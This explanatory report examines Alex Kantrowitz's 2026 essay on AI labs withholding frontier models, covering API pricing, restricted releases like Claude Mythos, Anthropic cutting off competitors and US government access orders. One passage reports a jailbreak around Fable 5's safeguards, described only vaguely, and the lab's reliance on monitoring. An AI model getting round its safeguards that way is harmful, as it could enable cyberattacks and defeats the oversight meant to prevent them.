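# Will AI labs keep their best models for their own products? The July 2026 Big Technology essay and what followed

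## How frontier models are sold, and what the essay said might change

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. These companies make money from their models mainly by running their own products, such as the chatbot ChatGPT and the coding tool Claude Code, and by letting other companies' software use the models for a fee that rises with use. Many businesses have built products on models they pay to use this way, including customer-service bots and tools for lawyers.

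In *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, a late July 2026 essay in the newsletter Big Technology, Alex Kantrowitz argued that AI labs may stop renting out their best models and instead use them to build products that competitors, left with the previous generation of models, cannot match. The argument is that a crowded field pushes down the price of access to models and moves the profit to products. Kantrowitz used the word "hoard" for this. A more neutral term is "withholding", which means that a lab uses a model internally or in its own products but does not sell it to outsiders. Kantrowitz offered this as a possibility rather than a firm forecast. The essay concedes that the scenario may seem unlikely and that withholding would probably destroy much of the labs' income from renting out models. It also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had disavowed the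 idea in an interview that same week.

### From a request to a bill

An API, or application programming interface, lets outside software send requests to a lab's model, and the software's maker pays for each use. For example, a company might sell contract-review software to law firms. A lawyer uploads a contract and asks which clauses are unusual. The software combines its own standing instructions, the contract and the lawyer's question into a message, adds the name of the model to use, and sends it to the lab. The lab's servers run the model and send back an answer. The software shows the answer to the lawyer, who may never learn whose model wrote it. The model's weights, the trained numbers that determine how it behaves, stay on machines run by the lab or by a cloud company that hosts the model.

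Before the model processes the message, the servers split it into tokens. A token is a short piece of text, which Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates at about four characters or three-quarters of an English word. The reply comes with a record of how many tokens went in and how many came out. The lab multiplies each count by a published rate and adds up the results. This is metered sale, in which the lab sells use of a model by the token, as a utility sells electricity by the kilowatt-hour.

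Anthropic's strongest generally available model for technical work in late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. For a typical job, Anthropic uses the example of an hour-long coding session with 50,000 tokens of input and 15,000 of output, or very roughly 37,000 words read and 11,000 written. At Fable 5.2's rates the bill comes to one dollar:

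| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 50,000 | $8 | $0.40 |
| Output | 15,000 | $40 | $0.60 |
| Total | 65,000 | | $1.00 |

The same token counts would also cost a dollar on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's top model, for which OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists identical rates. They would cost 50 cents on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at the list price of $4 and $20 that the programmer Simon Willison noted on 18 November 2026. These comparisons are rough because models differ in how many tokens they use for the same job. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists fewer output tokens on demanding tasks among the improvements, which would lower a customer's bill for those tasks even if rates stayed the same.

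Customers can pay less than the list price. Software often sends the same text repeatedly, such as a long contract about which the lawyer has ten questions, and labs charge much less for text that their servers have already processed and stored. If 40,000 of the task's 50,000 input tokens were already stored, they would be billed at Fable 5.2's rate of 20 cents per million, and the task would cost about 69 cents, not counting the initial storage charge. Anthropic also halves its rates for work that can wait, and negotiates discounts with large customers case by case.

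Labs also cap how much each paying customer can send. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the limits for that model, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. The lowest paying tier gets 500 requests and 500,000 tokens a minute, enough for about seven tasks of the size above, while the highest tier gets 40 million tokens a minute. Customers move to higher tiers as they spend more.

### What else a lab can do with a model

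In November 2026, OpenAI still normally sold metered access to its best public model. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra simultaneously in ChatGPT Work, its coding tool Codex and the API, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). Outside developers could call the model on the day it reached OpenAI's own customers. OpenAI's engineers could have started building with it earlier, and the launch date does not show how much earlier.

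Labs also sell access through their own subscriptions and applications. Subscribers to Claude, Anthropic's assistant, pay a fixed price for a usage allowance instead of paying per token. The weekly allowance on Anthropic's Max plan is five times that of the cheaper Pro plan, and Max subscribers can use up to half of it on Fable models. Pro subscribers must buy extra credits to use Fable. The plans come with a growing set of applications, including Claude Code for programming, Claude Design and Claude Slides. A company that sells presentation software built on Claude therefore has a supplier that also makes presentation software.

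Fable 5.2 is sold both by the token and by subscription. A lab can also sell a model by subscription only. Under this arrangement, called product-only access, customers can use a finished product that runs on the model, but their own software cannot call the model. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced two models on 12 October. Meta put Muse Wonder on its API but offered Muse Wonder Full only to subscribers of Muse Code, its coding product. Of the arrangements on the market in autumn 2026, this one looks most like what Kantrowitz described, but the motive is less clear. A lab might do this to give its coding tool an edge, or because it is short of computing capacity and wants to try an expensive model on a limited number of users first.

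Restricted release means that only approved customers get access, or that customers get access only for approved uses. For example, security teams must apply to Anthropic's verification programme to use the advanced hacking and defence abilities of Claude Mythos 5.2, and a similar programme exists for life scientists. Everybody else gets Fable 5.2, which passes many cybersecurity and biology questions to weaker models. Outside those fields, Mythos 5.2 may offer little extra. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. A gap that small would not give Anthropic's own products much of an advantage, and it fits the company's stated reason for the safeguards, which is that people could misuse these models for cyberattacks or bioweapons.

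A model under restricted release can still have an ordinary listed price, so a price alone doesn't show whether a model is generally available. Anthropic's rate card marks the earlier Mythos 5.1 as "limited availability" and lists it at $10 and $50 per million tokens, the same as the unrestricted Fable 5.1. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Cyber at $20 and $100 under the heading "Trusted Access".

A lab can also keep a model for internal use only. Its staff may use the model to write code, run research or help train the next model, but nobody outside the lab can use it in any form. Every new model goes through such a period while its maker tests it, as GPT-6.2 Astra did until 17 November. The period is relevant to Kantrowitz's argument when a lab extends it because the model is more valuable for internal use than on the market.

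Some developers publish their models' weights instead. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, run it and adapt it, within the terms of its licence. For example, The Rundown AI's *Consumer AI Tools* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as open-weight. Open-weight is a weaker standard than open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. In September 2026 Mozilla put the best open-weight model three points behind the leading closed model, at 60% of the price. Strong open-weight models limit the effect of withholding, because a lab can deprive its rivals only of ability they cannot get elsewhere.

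### Dependence on a supplier

The contract-review company has written its instructions for one model, tested its product on that model and set its prices with the lab's rates in mind. It cannot keep a copy of the model, so if the lab raises the price, lowers the cap on use, changes the model's behaviour or stops selling it, the company has to accept the new terms or rebuild part of its product around another model.

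Suppliers decide when to change the terms, sometimes without much warning. Anthropic's announcements for its Fable models include an apology to customers for the loss of access to Claude Fable 5 and a later notice that access was back. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning, which is extra training that adapts a model to a customer's own examples, to new users. Existing customers have invested work in their tuned models but can use them only until OpenAI retires the underlying models. Some changes help customers, though. Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less than Fable 5.1 did.

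Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned about this kind of lock-in in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that he advised companies to keep ownership of their data and to put a layer of software between their products and the models, so that they can switch AI providers. Fortune also noted that Microsoft sells such software. The advice is still sensible as long as another supplier sells a comparable model, because a switching layer then protects a customer against one supplier's price rise or outage. It would not help if all the labs with the best models withheld them at once.

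Open-weight models offer a firmer guarantee, since a company that has downloaded the weights can keep running them whatever the developer does. The Chinese lab DeepSeek raised its output prices in August 2026, by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 according to Mozilla, but customers could in principle take a downloadable model to another host. But a company needs hardware and skilled staff to run its own model. In Mozilla's developer survey, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to poor tooling rather than the models' ability.

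Selling through an API also exposes the lab to distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model a very large number of prompts, saves the answers and trains a different model to produce similar ones. The new model picks up some of the stronger one's ability, and the developer doesn't need the original weights. Anyone who can buy answers in bulk can try this, so any metered sale could give a rival training material. Labs respond by restricting what customers may do with the answers. According to Fortune, Nadella objected to these restrictions too, arguing that labs train freely on the open internet but do not let companies train on the labs' models in the same way. Product-only access makes bulk copying harder, because the answers arrive through an application and not in a form made for other software, and internal-only use prevents it completely.

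### Release, sale and sale to competitors

Discussions of withholding often conflate three questions: whether a lab releases a model at all, whether it sells the model through an API, and whether competitors may buy it. The answers, and the reasons for them, can differ for the same model.

Labs do not always decide whether their models are released. In July 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came out on the same day, Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* said the only important question about a new model had lately been whether the Trump administration would let anyone use it. If a lab holds back a model because officials object to its release, or because the lab itself considers the model too dangerous for general use, that is not evidence of whether the lab would rather sell it.

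A lab can release a model without selling it through an API. Meta released Muse Wonder Full, and any Muse Code subscriber could use it, but at launch no outside company could build a product on it. Counting only releases would therefore miss the change Kantrowitz had in mind.

A lab could refuse API access only to companies that make rival products and keep selling to hospitals, banks and law firms, or it could sell to everyone but forbid customers to train rival models on the answers. In late 2026 labs still sold to competitors on a large scale. Anthropic offered Fable 5.2 through Google Cloud, whose owner trains the Gemini models, and developers of coding tools could buy the model that runs in Claude Code. Kantrowitz suggests that a lab with a narrow lead may become unwilling to keep doing this. It would still release products to the public, but it would close the API for its best model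 because the buyers include companies it wants to beat.

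## 2019 to June 2026: how access to the best models came to be limited

AI labs were limiting access to their strongest models long before Kantrowitz wrote about it. OpenAI introduced its early restrictions mainly to prevent misuse. From 2025, Anthropic also refused to serve certain competitors, and in 2026 the US government began to influence who could use the newest models.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

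In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld its weights and published a much smaller version instead. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the full model, but hoped that withholding the weights would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish.

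In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called staged release for GPT-2. It published a version about a quarter of the full size and shared two larger ones, including the full model, with partners in AI and security research. OpenAI considered, among other things, how soon other groups could build something similar, since holding a model back achieves little once others have it. It published the full model that November. OpenAI had no commercial product yet, so withholding GPT-2 could not have helped it sell one.

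OpenAI launched its API in June 2020 and gave three reasons for selling access to its GPT-3 models instead of publishing them (OpenAI, 2020). The income would help pay for research. The models were so large and expensive to run that few small companies could have used the weights. And OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused the API, but could not take back weights that people had downloaded. Developers had to apply for access at first, and OpenAI reviewed each product before it went live.

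In 2020 the API was the more restrictive option, although Kantrowitz's essay treats it as the open arrangement that labs might abandon. OpenAI made an exception for Microsoft in September 2020, licensing GPT-3 for use in Microsoft's own products while continuing to sell other developers access through the API.

### Anthropic cuts off competitors

In June 2025, Anthropic cut off much of the direct access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a startup that makes an AI coding tool. It gave Windsurf less than five days' notice, according to State of AI's trade news article *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that the main reason was press reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for $3 billion. He said it would be "odd" for Anthropic to sell Claude to its competitor, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's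 $3B takeover news* (2025).

Kaplan also said that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and preferred to use it for lasting customers. Both reasons probably mattered, because a lab that cannot serve everybody has an obvious reason to drop a customer about to join a competitor. But Anthropic cut Windsurf off because of who might own it later, before the purchase was confirmed. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) pointed out that Windsurf was still an independent company, as far as outsiders knew.

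Anthropic revoked OpenAI's own access to its API later that summer. State of AI attributes this to benchmarking, or running tests to compare models. In January 2026 Anthropic also cut off engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, after discovering they were using Claude through Cursor, another coding tool. An xAI co-founder told staff that the team would be less productive for a while and would speed up work on its own coding models. Cutting off a competitor can therefore strengthen it in the long run, if it has the money and skill to build a replacement.

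In all three cases Anthropic kept selling the same models to other customers. It was choosing its buyers, and its contracts give it a lot of room to do so. State of AI compared the main labs' terms and found that Anthropic bars customers from building products that compete with its services. OpenAI and Google have narrower restrictions, on training competing models.

The difference would matter to the contract-review company described earlier if its supplier launched a product for lawyers. The narrower kind of restriction would allow the company to carry on as long as it did not use the supplier's model to train a competing one. Under Anthropic's wording, read literally, the company could be in breach without having changed anything.

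Anthropic does not enforce the wording that strictly. It sells Claude to Cursor, which competes with Claude Code, and Kaplan said in 2025 that Anthropic did not regard Cursor as a competitor. Narrower terms do not guarantee supply either. OpenAI used a clause about changes of ownership when it decided in August 2026 to stop supplying Cursor.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not put it on general sale. In Anthropic's tests, the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (security flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, gives these skills as the main reason for restricting access, because both attackers and defenders could use them.

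Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous models, did not require the restriction. The company also concluded that the risk of a catastrophe remained low. Anthropic therefore limited access based on its own judgement about cybersecurity, so outsiders could suspect other motives.

The approved users belonged to Anthropic's programme Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic has since extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

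These customers used the model through the usual kind of API, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The hour-long coding session that costs a dollar on Fable 5.2 would have cost about $3.13. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits, so many participants may have paid little or nothing.

Anthropic does not seem to have chosen partners to keep the model from competitors, since Google was one of them. But partners could use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity, so Google could not have built a better office assistant with it. Anthropic's staff did not have this limit, and had been using an early version widely since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Anthropic therefore had a stronger general-purpose model for its own work than any customer could buy.

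Some observers thought safety was not the whole explanation. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, described a suspicion that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve everybody, though Anthropic said its motive was purely safety. AIChief, an AI news site, suggested that selective release also protects a lab against distillation and gives it something special to offer large corporate customers. Exclusivity was also good marketing. *Release tension* (2026), an article in *The Economist*, described an Asian bank whose board summoned its chief executive within days to ask how the bank could join Glasswing.

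Anthropic's next step partly supports its own explanation. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that on 9 June the company launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use. If Anthropic had wanted to keep the model for its own products, it would have had little reason to sell it so widely after two months. The capacity explanation is harder to rule out, because Anthropic could have added computing power in the meantime.

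Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, well under half the price of Mythos Preview. Its safeguards could pass questions to an older model, but Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that at least 95% of early sessions ran entirely on Fable. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview.

One of Fable 5's limits had more to do with competition. At launch, the model restricted help with building highly capable AI. Anthropic soon revised the rule, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. The model now either refuses such a request or passes it to a weaker model, and tells the user which it has done. There are safety reasons to be careful about AI that helps build stronger AI, but the rule also makes the public model less useful to Anthropic's competitors.

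### The US government steps in

By then the US government was also trying to control access. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House asked Anthropic in the spring not to give Mythos Preview to more organisations, a request that Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* discussed. Officials feared that the wrong people could use the model's hacking capabilities, and that Anthropic did not have enough computing power to serve both more customers and the government.

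The White House had no specific legal power to stop Anthropic from adding customers, and the company could in theory have refused. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". OpenAI was also limiting access at the time. It was about to offer GPT-5.5-Cyber, a cybersecurity model, to organisations that defend critical systems.

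On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that made government review somewhat more formal by creating a voluntary process in which officials could examine a powerful new model for up to 30 days before its release. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* collected reactions. Ball thought the order was a mistake that laid the groundwork for compulsory licensing, and objected that the administration had classified the details. Dave Kasten, another commentator on AI policy, thought 30 days was a reasonable compromise but asked what officials would learn about models that labs use internally. Kasten noted that Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for about a month before the government knew of it. A review that begins shortly before release would miss a model that a lab never plans to release.

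The government went much further on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale. At 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an order to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everybody to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

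Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government did not publish the order when it issued it. The public knew its contents mainly from Anthropic, which said the letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood from officials that somebody had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

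Anthropic disputed that this justified a recall. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. No tester had found a method that unlocked Fable 5's hacking abilities in general. Anthropic conceded that somebody probably would one day, and said it relied on monitoring to catch such attacks quickly.

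Some people suspected a political motive. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, recalled that Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Ball said it was unclear whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Other critics blamed Anthropic for advertising the danger of its own models. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, compared its press releases to descriptions of a munition.

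The government relaxed the order in stages. By 28 June it had allowed Anthropic to serve a list of about 100 US companies and government agencies, including their foreign employees, according to the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026). He added that OpenAI had run into the same restrictions with its latest models. OpenAI first released these, the GPT-5.6 models, only to a limited group at the government's request, and made them generally available in July.

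On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export the two models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) also dates the end of the order to 30 June. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, after an announcement that Willison (2026) reproduced.

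### The cost of a delay

In late June, Ball described the commercial damage in a passage that Willison quoted. A lab spends an enormous amount on training a frontier model and earns much of it back in the few months when the model is widely available and still among the best. Competitors then catch up and profit margins shrink, so each week of delay shortens the time the lab has to recover its costs.

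If a model's profitable period lasts four months whether or not the model is on sale, Anthropic would have lost about 15% of that period for Fable 5 in the 18 days between the order and its withdrawal. Ball also argued that companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI to the whole world, and that nobody would spend $100 billion on a data centre to serve 100 approved customers.

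Ball had a professional interest in the issue because he had already announced that he was joining OpenAI, which faced the same restrictions, to work on AI policy (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*). His argument is still plausible, and it also applies to a lab that chooses to hold back a model. Such a lab gives up several months of its best sales, so its own use of the model has to earn more than those sales would have.

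### Predictions that labs would stop selling

Before the essay, several people had predicted that labs would find it worthwhile to keep their best models, but they disagreed about what the labs would do with them. In April, soon after the Mythos announcement, AIChief reported software engineer David Crawshaw's prediction that labs would continue to reserve their top model for large corporate customers. That would shut out small developers, but the labs would still be selling access.

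In an essay dated 10 May, Kyars (2026) expected labs to move from supplying models to selling complete software systems built around a model. In Kyars's view, a business that had connected such a system to its data, security and daily work would not leave just because an open model became 10% cheaper. This resembles Kantrowitz's view of where the profits will go, but a lab could follow this strategy without closing its API.

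One day later, Abramovitch (2026) clearly predicted that labs would keep models in-house for profit, using them to run businesses of their own. The prediction appeared in *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, a post discussed on the online forum LessWrong. Like Ball, Abramovitch started from the premise that a new model commands a high price only briefly. Open-weight developers could catch up within 6 to 12 months, partly through distillation, and customers could easily switch. Ball concluded that labs need to sell quickly and widely, but Abramovitch doubted that selling would ever cover the rising cost of training.

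The main example was financial trading, an industry with about $200 billion a year in net trading revenue by Abramovitch's estimate. A trading advantage loses value as more people use it. In the discussion, Abramovitch described a 1% difference in the price of bitcoin between two exchanges, with $100 million of trading volume a year. A trader who alone knows about the difference can make $1 million. If a second trader joins in, competition might reduce the difference to 0.5%, leaving $500,000 in total, or $250,000 each if they split it equally. The first trader would lose $750,000 and the second would gain only $250,000, so the second could never pay the first enough to make sharing worthwhile.

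The same logic would apply to a model that is unusually good at reading company earnings reports, but not to most of what customers do with AI. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patient records loses nothing when another hospital does the same, so a lab can sell to both at full price. Abramovitch accepted that many businesses are like this, and suggested that labs might still sell the public their second-best models, or models without the skills needed for trading.

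There was little evidence that any of this had begun. Abramovitch wrote that labs were keeping models in-house for longer than safety testing required, and mentioned Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio, which might help it discover drugs. Abramovitch also repeated a rumour that the AI company SSI was trading with its own models. When a reader asked for the source, Abramovitch linked to a single social media post and said the rumour was common.

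Readers raised several objections in the comments on *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*. One reader asked why shopping centre owners rent out their units instead of running the shops themselves. Abramovitch answered that shopkeepers are specialists and that most shops, unlike trading, earn too little to tempt the landlord.

The same reader wondered what a lab would gain if everybody else could do the same a year later. Abramovitch thought the lead was closer to six months. Even a six-month lead could be worth a lot in trading, where profits arrive at once, or in drug discovery, where the first company to find a compound can patent it. It would be worth less in a business that competitors could easily enter later.

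*The Last Company*, a blog post from the same month, described a hypothetical lab whose next model was five times as intelligent as Mythos. It argued that the lab should never release such a model to the public, because the lab could use it to take over knowledge work across the economy. The post treated distillation as a fairly small danger and researchers taking what they knew to other labs as a larger one.

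Another commenter on Abramovitch's post expected labs to start with software, because their managers understand software companies far better than pharmaceutical ones. Kantrowitz proposed something similar in July. But Big Technology disagreed with *The Last Company*'s advice that a lab with an enormous lead should keep its model. It argued that such a lab should sell at a high price, and that withholding makes more sense when the lead is narrow.

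## July 2026: the essay's argument and its premises

### The price war

Within about eight days in July 2026, three companies released models that competed with those of OpenAI and Anthropic at much lower prices. In mid-July, Kantrowitz compared them with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 matched Opus on some benchmarks at a fraction of the price. Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's SpaceX, cost less than half as much as Opus and was competitive on coding tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was expensive to run because it had 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, but Moonshot planned to publish them, which would let any hosting company sell access to the model and compete on price.

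Anthropic sold a stronger model than Opus 4.8, Fable 5, to which it had restored access on 1 July. Evans (2026) judged on 12 July that the new Grok and Muse Spark models were still slightly behind the leaders in ability. But Grok offered one of the best ratios of performance to price, and Evans thought buyers had suddenly begun to care much more about that ratio. Mark Zuckerberg said that existing models were too expensive, and Meta began selling its own to outside developers. Microsoft was apparently starting to replace OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with its own in some Excel and Outlook features.

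The timing was bad for OpenAI and Anthropic, which were preparing to go public and had spent heavily, assuming the best models would earn very high returns. Others were pleased, including Gavin Baker, an investor at Atreides Management, who said that if two or three labs kept 90% margins on running models, it would be bad for every other part of the industry, from power companies to software makers.

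Kantrowitz concluded that the profit would move to products, and pointed out that Anthropic was already moving towards them. A year earlier most of its business had come through the API, but Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, told Kantrowitz in May that products now played a much bigger role. Kantrowitz now thought the valuable part might be the "wrapper", which is what sceptics had for years called a product built on somebody else's model. They had expected the models to make such products unnecessary.

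### From cheaper models to withheld models

The mid-July article did not suggest that labs would stop selling their models. Kantrowitz added that step in the essay about two weeks later.

The essay's first premise is that many labs will compete at the frontier. Kantrowitz now expected five, six or seven, whereas investors had hoped that one or two would pull far ahead and charge whatever they liked. Chinese companies were giving away their models' weights. Google, Meta and SpaceX were running what Kantrowitz called "profit-insensitive" projects, which the companies' other income could support even if the models earned little.

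More sellers mean lower prices for metered access to models. Kantrowitz expected some labs to stay better at particular tasks or have more computing capacity, so models would not become fully interchangeable. But the markup would still shrink, and most of the profit would go to the companies with the best products and to the owners of the computers that run them. A lab that wanted a high return would then have to sell its own products, often in competition with its API customers.

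Kantrowitz thought the labs had a good chance of winning. Established software companies have ageing products and rigid organisations, and have not yet made use of what existing models can do. These companies and any new startup can still catch up if everybody can buy the best model, but if a lab keeps it, only the lab's products improve. Suppose the lab that supplies the contract-review company launches its own legal product on a new, withheld model. The lab's product detects that a clause on page 3 contradicts one on page 43, and the company's product, running on the previous generation, misses it. Some law firms would switch to the lab's product even if they preferred the company's design.

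How a lab should act depends, in the essay, on how far ahead it is:

| The lab's position | Suggested strategy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One or two labs have a long lead | Sell the best models at a high markup | Buyers have no good alternative |
| Several labs are about level | Sell products built on the models | Competition has removed much of the profit from the models |
| The lab has a narrow lead | Keep the best model and build products with it | Competitors must build with the previous generation |

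Kantrowitz placed OpenAI and Anthropic in the last row. Whether each strategy would earn the most depends on quantities the essay does not estimate, such as how much API revenue a lab would lose and how many customers its new products would gain.

Kantrowitz admits that losing API revenue would be a severe blow, just as the labs were trying to attract stock-market investors. He also expects that keeping the newest models from the public would be the labs' most controversial decision yet. But he predicts that better products would please investors, and that financial pressure might push labs into a plan that looks unlikely today. These points are hard to reconcile, because API revenue would disappear immediately while a new product might need months or years to replace it, and a lab under financial pressure would struggle to wait that long.

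### How narrow was the lead?

In July 2026, competitors would have lost less if one lab had withheld its model than if two had. Evans considered OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models roughly equal to Fable 5. The leading labs had been overtaking each other every month or two since the start of 2025, and Evans saw no clear way for any of them to build a lasting lead.

OpenAI and Anthropic were about level, with a narrow lead over everyone else, so if Anthropic alone had stopped selling Fable 5, the contract-review company could have moved to GPT-5.6 and lost little. Kantrowitz's strategy would have worked best if both labs had withheld their models at about the same time, but each would have had a reason to keep selling and pick up the other's customers.

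If both had withheld their best models, competitors would have had to use models from Google, Meta or SpaceX, or an open-weight model. The gap between open and closed models roughly indicates what those competitors would have lost. Mozilla collected several measurements of it in September, including ones from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and the research group Epoch AI. Epoch published a separate estimate for cybersecurity, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, in October. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka recalculated the gap from Artificial Analysis scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

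| Date (2026) | Measure | How far open-weight models trailed closed ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from Mozilla | 3 points |
| 1 September | Epoch Capabilities Index, from Mozilla | 5 points (the average gap is 8 points, or about 4 months) |
| September | Length of task completed, estimated by Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| 16 October | Cybersecurity, Epoch | 6 to 7 months |
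| 3 December | Artificial Analysis scores, Raschka | About 3 months |

The estimate based on task length uses data from METR, an evaluation group that measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla found that this length doubled every 5.5 months for closed models, and that open models reached the same level 4.4 months later. That delay is 0.8 of a doubling, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times (2 to the power of 0.8) as long as open models can. When the best closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the best open one can handle tasks of about 7 hours.

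Open models were also improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This estimate is an extrapolation, and Mozilla noted that the gap reopens with each cycle of releases. If labs withheld their newest closed models, open developers could no longer distil them, which could slow their progress.

The size of the lead depends heavily on the task. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a computer's command line, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol 88.8. Kimi K3 beat the closed models in most categories of a contest for website and interface code. But on FrontierSWE, a test of real software repairs, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 86.6 to 81.2. Its advantage was larger in professional knowledge work, where it led by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer its work about 63% of the time. A withheld model would therefore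 have helped a lab's legal product more than its website builder.

The later figures support the idea of a narrow lead over open-weight models, but the frontier was less crowded than Kantrowitz suggested. In November, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 on its Intelligence Index and Meta's Muse Wonder at 44. That score did not cover Meta's stronger model, Muse Wonder Full, which other companies could not buy through an API. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the best closed models. The three-month figure was for a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a company that could not use Chinese models would have lost much more if the leading labs had stopped selling.

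### Who earns the profit?

Kantrowitz's claim that competition lowers the value of metered models is clearly right about older levels of ability. According to Mozilla, the list price of the cheapest model about as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell roughly 60-fold in 45 months. Prices for the newest models did not follow that pattern. *Three theses on AI value capture*, a May 2026 essay by Garicano and Saa-Requejo, used Claude Opus 4.6 as an example of frontier pricing, at $25 per million output tokens. A month later, Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $50. A lab could still charge more for a better model, at least for a while.

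Some people expected this premium to last. Lambert, an AI researcher, argued in *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* (2026) that people who depend on coding agents will keep paying for the best one because they can see how much more they get done. Lambert said $2,000 a month would be worth paying. Closed labs can also design their models, software and computer systems to work together, whereas an open model has to run on many different systems. Lambert expected a few labs to dominate the market, as a few companies dominate cloud computing.

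Yet Lambert also predicted that the labs' API businesses would decline. He expected labs to release their best models to API customers later, to save scarce computing capacity, make distillation harder and concentrate on more profitable uses. He thought these effects would become clear over five to ten years. Kantrowitz thought labs might withhold models because selling them would become less profitable, while Lambert thought labs would delay selling them because they were so valuable. Evidence that the best models keep their high prices would therefore weaken Kantrowitz's reasoning, but labs could still hold those models back for the reasons Lambert gave.

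Garicano and Saa-Requejo expected most of the value to go to companies other than the labs. Nothing ties a business to a model the way friends keep users on Facebook, and switching can be as simple as changing a setting. Open-weight models also limit what the labs can charge. MiniMax M2.5, the most widely used Chinese model at the time, cost $1.15 per million output tokens, about 1/22 of the price of Opus 4.6. One reader objected that Chinese models were falling further behind, citing a US government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kimi K3 appeared two months later and weakened that objection.

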